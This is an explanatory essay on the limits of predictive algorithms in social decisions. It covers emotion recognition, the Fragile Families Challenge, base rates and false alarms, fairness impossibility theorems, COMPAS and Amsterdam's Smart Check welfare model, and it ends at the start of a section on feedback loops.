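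Microsoft used to sell a service that inferred emotion from faces alone. The company claimed the service could detect eight states, including contempt, and described them as universal across cultures. It closed the feature to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft to Limit Access to its Facial Recognition Technologies*. Its stated reasons included privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and doubts that the link between face and feeling holds across regions and groups. Fortune (2022) quotes Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, as saying that AI systems must be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve". The withdrawal was narrower than some headlines suggested. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* says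 it covered only the Azure Face product, and that Microsoft promised only careful analysis for other systems.

### What newer emotion models learn

Recent models take in video, sound and text together, and their scores look much better. The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) reports results on DFEW, a collection of film clips that annotators labelled by emotion. Emotion-LLaMA, a model adapted for emotion recognition, labelled 77% of clips correctly after training on the collection. It got 93% of the happy clips right, 44% of the fearful ones and 3% of the disgusted ones. Disgusted clips are rare, so this failure hardly affects the overall score. General-purpose models did worse than specialised ones, but that comparison is a year old and the ranking may have changed.

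The labels are a deeper problem than the scores. They record what annotators thought an actor was expressing, and annotators often disagree. *Beyond Text* (2026) measured their agreement on IEMOCAP, a widely used set of acted conversations, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Annotators largely agreed on valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling seemed (alpha of 0.680), but much less on named emotions such as sadness or frustration (0.279).

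Actors may also make emotions look more consistent than they are, although even actors' expressions vary. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions, and viewers judged the same photograph differently once they knew the scenario. Test sets also vary in how much the words alone reveal the emotion. If the transcript includes "I'm furious", a model can label the clip correctly without using the voice. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely measured how much the words reveal.

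The best evidence on the other side comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analyzed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they saw. It found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another, a far richer set than a short list of stock expressions. This suggests that older software had trouble partly because its labels were crude. But a pattern across tens of thousands of videos can be real and still be too weak for an employer to judge what one applicant feels.

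Whether redesign can work depends on the system's purpose. A film archive that wants to find clips viewers would call sad can succeed, because it only needs to predict viewers' opinions. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant is anxious needs to predict what she feels, which may differ from what observers see. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) addresses this gap and tries to predict people's own reports of emotion from observers' labels. Even those reports are a doubtful standard in a job interview, because an anxious applicant has good reason to say she is calm.

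### The Fragile Families Challenge

Unlike feelings, many life outcomes, such as eviction, are easy to record once they have happened but hard to predict.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, which used data from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Teams received nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. In total, 160 teams built models to predict these outcomes for the other families.

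The organisers scored predictions with R², which is 0 for a model no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with guessing the average, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, and an R² of 0.05 by less than 3%, because the typical error is proportional to the square root of 1 − R². The winning models were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables that a social scientist might have picked by hand.

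The pattern of errors may be more informative than the scores. Errors depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique, so different methods tended to fail on the same families, as one would expect if the data lacked the information that set those families apart.

The contest does not prove a limit on prediction, however. A better design might succeed where 160 attempts failed, and a few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning. Salganik and colleagues wrote only of practical limits in some settings.

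### Why a better algorithm adds so little

Part of the limit can be proved. The argument appears in Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, and it starts from the fact that a model must give the same prediction to any two people whose recorded data are identical. Suppose 100 pupils have exactly the same records and 30 of them later drop out. A model can give all 100 a risk of 30%, and nothing cleverer is possible. Let x stand for one pattern of data, n_x for the number of people who share it, q_x for the share of them who have the outcome, and N for everyone. If we score predictions by their squared error, the lowest average error any model can reach is

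E_min = the sum over all x of (n_x / N) × q_x × (1 − q_x).

For the 100 pupils this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The formula does not depend on the algorithm, so a new algorithm cannot lower the figure, but new data can if it splits the 100 into groups with different dropout rates. Some causes of dropout, however, occur after the data is collected. If a pupil leaves school because her father dies the following spring, no record from this autumn will show it.

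The theorem sets a floor for a given set of data but doesn't show how close existing models are to it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that they are often close. It cites a comparison in which a linear model with two inputs predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, an American risk tool with access to 137 inputs.

More data has not improved prediction much either. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used administrative records on 274,515 German jobseekers, about 65 times as many people as there were families in the Challenge. They trained a modern machine-learning model to predict how long each new spell of unemployment would last, and its R² was 0.15. A decision tree only four questions deep did almost as well. Newer language models might extract more from free text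 such as caseworkers' notes, but the same formula would still apply, with the notes counted as part of x.

### Rare outcomes and false alarms

A system can also be accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Let b be the base rate, the share of people who have the outcome. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of those people whom the system flags, and t the specificity, the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. The false positive rate is 1 − t. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the outcome, is then

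PPV = (s × b) / [s × b + (1 − t) × (1 − b)].

Suppose a system with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens one million people, and 1 in 1,000 has the outcome. The system correctly flags 990 of the 1,000 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 without it, which is 9,990 people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 990 / 10,980, or about 9%, so about ten of every eleven flags are false. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add ten correct flags and leave the PPV at about 9%.

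Reaching a PPV of 50% depends on specificity. False alarms can't outnumber the 990 correct alarms, so the false positive rate among the 999,000 people without the outcome must fall to 990 / 999,000, or about 0.1%. That requires a specificity of about 99.9%, with a tenth as many false alarms.

| Base rate | Correct alarms per million people | False alarms per million people | PPV | Specificity needed for a PPV of 50% |
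|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 99.99% |

A tool can therefore fail simply because it is used in a new place. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use to decide whom to hold before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. The tool's risk thresholds are badly wrong there, so courts detain too many people.

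*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside evaluation of a widely used model from the software company Epic that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. If 7 in 100 patients have sepsis, the model catches about 2.3 cases per 100 patients with 18 alerts, so roughly one alert in eight is correct. Staff who get seven false alerts for every correct one may start to ignore them all.

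A system can still work when its targets are rare. Wanted people are rare on a London street, yet the police there report very few false alerts from their cameras. Face matching can be specific enough to find rare targets because two photographs of the same face have a lot in common. A person's records are much more weakly related to whether he will commit a crime next year, and no known method of predicting this gets near 99.9% specificity without missing almost everyone who will commit one.

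A second check can also help. If another test with the same accuracy examines the 10,980 people flagged in the example, it keeps about 980 of the real cases and only 100 of the false ones, which raises the PPV to 91%. This works only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. A second model trained on the same data will tend to repeat the first model's errors, and so will an official who trusts the score. A blood test can provide an independent check on a questionnaire, but it cannot show whether someone will commit a crime next year.

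### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues turned these limits into a general argument. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes software that predicts which streets need patrols, because that concerns places, and essay-marking software, because that copies past human judgments. It also excludes software that applies written benefit rules.

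Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples of predictive systems and studied eight in detail. Developers usually promise that such systems are accurate, fair and cheap. The researchers argue that seven recurring flaws undercut those promises and that engineering cannot easily remove them. Readers can accept this argument without any moral objection to prediction, because it judges the systems by what their developers claim.

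One flaw is that a model usually predicts a stand-in for what the user cares about.

| System | What the user wants to know | What the model predicts | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk from releasing a defendant | Re-arrest within two years, or a missed court date | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
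| ImpactPro | Medical need | Healthcare costs | Who joins a programme for high-risk patients |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |

Arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) therefore put validity before fairness, because adjusting a model to treat groups equally may be pointless or even harmful if the model does not predict what its users think it predicts. Some stand-ins are better than others, however. Coston and colleagues also describe a check on the Allegheny tool, which found that children with higher scores were more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later. A developer who finds that costs are a poor guide to medical need can train the model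 on a better measure, which is ordinary internal redesign.

Even a correct prediction may not show what to do, and this flaw is harder to repair. A student may be very likely to leave college because she is moving to another city, and tutoring will not keep her there. Someone less likely to leave might stay if he got help. To find out who benefits, a college has to help some students and not others, then wait for the results. Past data can be misleading. One hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital had acted on that prediction, it would have removed the care that kept the risk low.

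The list also includes the limits to prediction, differences between the training data and the setting where the system is used, unequal error rates between groups, and people changing their behaviour to get a better score. The last flaw is that letting people properly contest decisions requires staff to explain and review them, which uses up the savings. A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, deployed in 2013, led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, many of whom had no way to correct the data behind the accusations.

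Wang and colleagues' evidence that redesign fails has limits. They chose the eight systems for being consequential and widespread, so the cases cannot show how common the flaws are in general, and for some systems the evidence is only partial. They also concede that methods exist for learning which interventions work, but argue that these methods need new data, extra assumptions and often years of waiting, so a vendor could no longer sell a cheap product that works anywhere. For several of the flaws, then, the choice is between a sound system and a quick, cheap one, and an agency willing to pay for experiments and appeals could avoid much of the harm.

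They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful, instead of leaving critics to show that it is. Normal Tech, a newsletter by two of the four researchers, describes a 27-question rubric for putting this into practice. The February 2023 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract Wang and colleagues published in 2024 says that its problems cause it to "fail on its own terms", a milder claim that is easier to defend. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions rely on underdeveloped notions of legitimacy and neglect the political philosophy on the subject. Poor accuracy alone cannot settle whether a system is legitimate, since many people consider a lottery for school places fair even though it predicts nothing.

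### Whether people predict any better

A judge or a caseworker has to make the same decisions without the software, and usually predicts no better. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued this in 1954, and Recht sets out the evidence since. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board by counting how many of 21 yes-or-no factors were in their favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would succeed, they were correct 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the score. When they predicted that a man would fail, they were correct 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the score. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the score gave a prediction for everyone.

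Later reviews reached similar conclusions. A meta-analysis of 136 predictions found mechanical rules clearly more accurate than human experts in 46% of them, about equal in 48%, and clearly less accurate in under 6%. In another, of 48 predictions, the results favoured statistical methods in 52% and experts in 10%.

Recht thinks the result is sound but partly follows from the terms of the contest. Both sides get the same machine-readable data, the question has only a few possible answers, and the score is average success. Under those terms the best strategy is to follow past frequencies, as a statistical rule does. Meehl's own example of what the rule misses is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays and has just broken his leg. A colleague would know he is staying at home. But such insights help her in the contest only if she has enough of them, and few enough false ones, to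 raise her average.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that removing a model removes the errors, since the official who takes over may make more of them. It is a weaker reply to Wang and colleagues, because a model can be better than a caseworker and still be wrong most of the time. It also gives little support to elaborate machine learning, since Burgess's method needed only addition. The credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models did only slightly better than simple regression and kept the simple ones because people could understand them. An agency persuaded by Meehl could adopt a short published checklist, which is easier to challenge than a commercial product.

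Accurate prediction is also only a step towards the result an agency wants. Liu and colleagues argue for comparing a prediction system with what the institution would otherwise do, and for measuring what happens to people. Results have been mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-guided advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, but the trial did not separate the effect of the data from that of the advice. Wisconsin's dropout predictor seems to have had little or no effect. In New Jersey, pretrial detention fell by 67% after the state replaced judges' discretion with a risk score, but wider reforms in the justice system make it hard to say how much the score contributed. In an earlier pilot, employment caseworkers mostly ignored the software, so it had no chance to help.

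### When better prediction is worth its cost

Suppose an employment office has a predictor that is weak but better than nothing. It could pay for a better one, or it could hire staff and interview more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two with a number they call the prediction-access ratio:

PAR = (extra people in need found by screening more) / (extra people in need found by predicting better).

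If more interviews would find 15 additional people in need and a better model would find 5, the interviews are the better purchase if they cost less than three times as much as the better model.

In a mathematical model with bell-shaped outcomes and errors, they prove that the ratio is at least 1 across most of the range where real systems operate. The result applies to small, equal steps in R² and in the share of people screened, when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the office screens no more people than there are in the group it is looking for. Improving prediction helps more than screening more people mainly when an office starts with no useful predictor or when its system is already nearly perfect.

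In the German records, about 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. By interviewing the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk, an office would find 28% of these long-term cases, nearly three times as many as by choosing at random. Interviewing 25% would find 56% of them, and interviewing about 40% would find three quarters. Replacing the full model with the one-page decision tree would lose only 1% to 8% of the cases found. A model with an R² of 0.15 is therefore useful, provided the office treats its predictions as a rough guide to whom to interview first and has enough staff for the interviews.

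The calculation assumes that a false alarm does no harm. That is usually reasonable for programmes that offer help, where a jobseeker might spend an hour in an unnecessary interview about training. It fails for a tool that selects families for investigation or defendants for jail. In those cases, the office can't make up for a weak predictor by screening more people, because it would wrongly burden more of them.

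## When unequal base rates make fairness criteria conflict

A weak predictor used to select people for jail or investigation can also burden some groups more than others. Engineers can reduce part of this disparity by fixing the data or the model. But if the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, a system that treats both groups equally by one reasonable standard will usually treat them unequally by another.

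### What equal treatment can mean

Suppose a court gives each defendant a risk score, flags everyone above a cutoff as high risk, and later learns who reoffended. Researchers often use these four criteria to check whether the score treats two groups equally.

| Criterion | What must be the same in both groups |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Among people with a given score, the share who reoffend |
| Equal positive predictive value (PPV) | Among flagged people, the share who reoffend |
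| Equal false positive rate (FPR) | Among people who do not reoffend, the share whom the system flags |
| Equal false negative rate (FNR) | Among people who reoffend, the share whom the system fails to flag |

A judge has good reason to want calibration and equal PPV, because without them the same score or flag indicates different chances of reoffending for defendants from different groups. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is his chance of being wrongly flagged.

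A calibrated score can still have unequal positive predictive values in two groups. If most flagged people in one group score just above the cutoff and most in the other score far above it, the flag will be right more often in the second group.

### How base rates force a choice

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single formula links PPV, the two error rates and the base rate. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives

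FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.4 in both groups, but 50% of group A reoffends and only 30% of group B does.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| False flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

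Someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who will not reoffend, even though flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

The court could equalise the false positive rates, but only by giving up something else. To lower group A's rate to 17% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the system would have to miss 74% of the reoffenders in group A instead of 40%. Alternatively, the court could accept unequal PPVs. If both groups had a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 30%, 67% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with only 46% in group B.

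Better prediction narrows the gap between the two groups' false positive rates. With a PPV of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 10% and about 4%. The ratio between them would not change, because with equal PPVs and false negative rates it depends only on the base rates. One group would still face more than double the other's risk of a wrongful flag, though far fewer people would be wrongly flagged.

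Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cutoff. They use a strict form of calibration in which, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 within each group must have the outcome. They also require that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that the same is true of people who do not have it.

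A few lines of algebra show why these conditions conflict. Let y be the average score of the people in a group who have the outcome and x the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Rearranging gives

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when y is 1 and x is 0. The score must then be 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone else, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, all the conditions can be met only if the groups have equal base rates.

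Neither proof depends on how the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies equally to human decision-makers. A new algorithm can reduce errors only as far as the data allow, and it cannot change how common the outcome is in each group. The conflict therefore remains even under the best achievable design, unless the data permit perfect prediction.

### The COMPAS dispute

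The dispute that prompted both papers began in 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending. Using records from Broward County, Florida, it concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, they were about half as likely as white defendants to get a low-risk score.

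Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Other researchers found the scores well calibrated. Chouldechova examined the same data, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and confirmed that both sides' figures were broadly right.

The police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted any score above 4 as high risk. Chouldechova's regression estimates imply that at this cutoff the false positive rate was about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Some critics thought the cutoff should be 7, but the gap was still considerable at that cutoff.

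The formula shows how much of this gap the base rates can explain. The PPV for white defendants was 59%, and this and their false positive rate imply a false negative rate of about 47%. With the same PPV and false negative rate, Black defendants would have had a false positive rate of about 38%. The observed 45% is higher mainly because COMPAS missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended.

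Whether the gap matters depends on what courts do with the score. Chouldechova considered a simple hypothetical rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average sentences of the two groups then differ by

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

Based on the COMPAS figures, the average sentence of Black defendants who will not reoffend would be about 2.6 months longer if the minimum sentence were zero and the maximum were 12 months. If officials used the score to offer help instead, being wrongly flagged could benefit a defendant.

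Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk score were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

The base rates may be inaccurate, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. In 2015, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the gap between the recorded base rates will be larger or smaller than the true gap. The theorem still applies to the recorded outcomes, but part of the conflict between fairness criteria may then come from policing.

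### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam faced these choices when it tried to build a fair system for checking welfare applications. The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the scandal over false fraud accusations against Dutch parents broke. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later examined it with the city's cooperation. The MIT Technology Review article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

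When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted an algorithm to take over the first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

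Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how each input affects a score. Its 15 inputs included previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes the model as advisory only. One employee would check whether the flag was justified, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. These checks protect applicants from an automatic refusal, but someone wrongly flagged could still be investigated.

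Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes several problems caused by training the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The labels recorded whether city staff had considered a case worth investigating, a judgment the city admitted was subjective. If staff had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn to repeat that error. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

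The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and advocates, objected. In response, the city used fewer inputs and dropped age. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

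### The first bias test

The city's fairness criterion was that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group, counting everyone in the group and not only those without errors. Lighthouse Reports calls this measure, which is not among the four above, the false positive share. The city reasoned that a wrongful investigation does harm, so all groups should bear that harm equally. It rejected equal PPV because it thought that criterion measured the efficiency of predictions more than their effect on vulnerable people.

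In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications. Human experts reviewed the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. Test figures published by Lighthouse Reports show that the original model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

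| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share whom it wrongly flagged (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| PPV | 60% | 67% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fare worse on PPV, because a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong than a flagged non-Dutch applicant.

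The city also tested its caseworkers for comparison, which agencies rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and women than men. The model would therefore have replaced one pattern of unequal treatment with another.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labeled "investigation worthy", they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. This weakened the association between the label and non-Western nationality in the training data, so the retrained model relied less on inputs that correlated with having a non-Western nationality.

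In testing, the corrected model met the city's criterion, wrongly flagging nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also largely disappeared, and in an internal test the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in PPV grew substantially. The original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. The developers had tried to correct only differences linked to migration. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could pass a test on nationality and still treat migrant women unfairly.

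In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The city's register entry dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The differences between groups also reappeared, mostly in the opposite direction.

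| Screening | By nationality, more often wrongly flagged | By sex, more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Nearly equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the table suggests. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process by that point, so the city could no longer compare the two.

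In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with such a biased algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the project altogether in autumn 2024.

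Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said this avoided the problem, since many objections to the model also apply to the caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### What the theorem explains about Smart Check

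The theorem explains much of the original model's result. The model's published rates imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labeled as worth investigating. If we put the non-Dutch base rate into Chouldechova's formula but keep the PPV and false negative rate for Dutch applicants, the false positive rate is 43%, close to the observed 44%. Given those labels, no algorithm with similar accuracy could have made every measure equal for both groups.

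The theorem also explains why reweighting improved one measure and worsened another. Even if the model had fully met the city's criterion by wrongly flagging 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged about 26% of the Dutch applicants labelled "not worth investigating" and 35% of the non-Dutch applicants with that label, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had it. This calculation assumes the labels are correct. If caseworkers were too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference in base rates came from labelling errors, and better labels would reduce the conflict.

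The theorem does not explain why the live pilot failed. When base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot meet every fairness criterion, but it can meet one, and the city asked for only one. The theorem gives no reason for the false positive share to become unequal again, for the difference to change direction, or for the model to find no more errors than caseworkers did.

A more likely cause of the large number of flags is the cutoff score of 0.56, which was probably too low because the developers trained the model on cases where more than half deserved investigation, then used it on applications where far fewer did. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix with a higher cutoff. But that would not necessarily remove the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which is harder to explain. The subjective labels and the gap between past investigations and new applications may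 both have contributed to it.

Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications is a small number once we divide them into groups. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or about 22% more women. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 200 men and 244 women, that would still be about 22% more women, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about 1% of the time. The city's tests also compared several kinds of group, which makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance.

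Outsiders can't fully settle these questions. Data protection law kept the city from releasing individual records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and gave them the totals. When the staff repeated some of the analysis, they could not exactly reproduce their earlier results, although Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

Smart Check is therefore weak evidence that a fair welfare algorithm is impossible. The labels and the limits of prediction made the conflict between criteria unavoidable, but another year of work might have corrected the cutoff and improved the labels. Smart Check is better evidence that passing a bias test on old data does not guarantee fair treatment of new applicants.

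### Living with the conflict

The theorem rules out exact equality on every measure, but small differences may be tolerable. If the base rates in the earlier example were 32% and 30% instead of 50% and 30%, the false positive rates would be about 19% and 17%. Chouldechova found that allowing even slightly unequal PPVs makes a wide range of error rates possible. By her COMPAS figures, if Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, a high-risk score would be right about 70% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

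Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a system can come close to meeting all their conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. When base rates differ between groups as much as they do in Broward County, the people in charge still have to decide which inequality to accept.

Using a different cutoff for each group can equalise error rates, but this is sometimes unlawful. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that British law prohibits treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, even when the groups do differ in risk. If a court required a higher score before flagging Black defendants, it could flag a white defendant but not a Black defendant with the same score. Sargeant and Magnusson also criticise fairness research for treating unequal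 predictions as proof of discrimination without separating real differences between people from errors in a model's estimates.

The choice of criterion is therefore partly legal and political. Officials can make it openly by publishing the measure they chose, their reasons, and the results on the measures they rejected. The false positive rate deserves particular weight when a flag leads to punishment, but the false negative rate, the share of people in need whom the system misses, matters more when a flag brings help.

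Amsterdam explained its choice unusually well, but its elected council did not make it. Members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said the council was "being informed" when it should have debated what counts as bias and whether profiling is justified.

The people a system will judge may also want something different from what officials expect. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys that asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to make welfare decisions faster, but with more applicants wrongly rejected. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than non-recipients, who overestimated how much recipients would trust AI even when they were paid for accurate guesses. Being able to appeal to a human raised trust only slightly. The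 choices were hypothetical, but the results are a reason not to substitute the majority's opinion for the recipients' own.

Governments can also change the base rates. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in the university's magazine, Cursor, she said these methods can measure a difference but can't determine whether it is justified. She suggested that preventing fraud might be a better use of money than building and maintaining an algorithm to detect it.

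In Amsterdam, benefit recipients must report every change that could affect their eligibility, and some mistakes probably happen because the rules are complex. Suppose simpler forms cut the share of applications with errors from 50% to 20% in one group and from 30% to 15% in another. If both groups kept a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4, the false positive rate would fall from 40% to 10% in the first group and from 17% to 7% in the second. A model may not keep the same PPV when errors become rarer, but there would also be fewer errors to find.

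De Zwart proposed changing the system's purpose, asking why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system would still make mistakes, possibly more for some groups than others, but a wrongly flagged person would receive an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of an investigation.

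## When using a system changes what it measures

The fairness calculations took recorded base rates as given, but using a system can change what gets recorded. The best-studied example is predictive policing, the use of past crime data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. When a police force uses these forecasts to decide where to patrol, the patrols help produce the next set of crime records. The software may then learn partly from its own effects, which is known as a feedback loop.

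### From records to patrols and back

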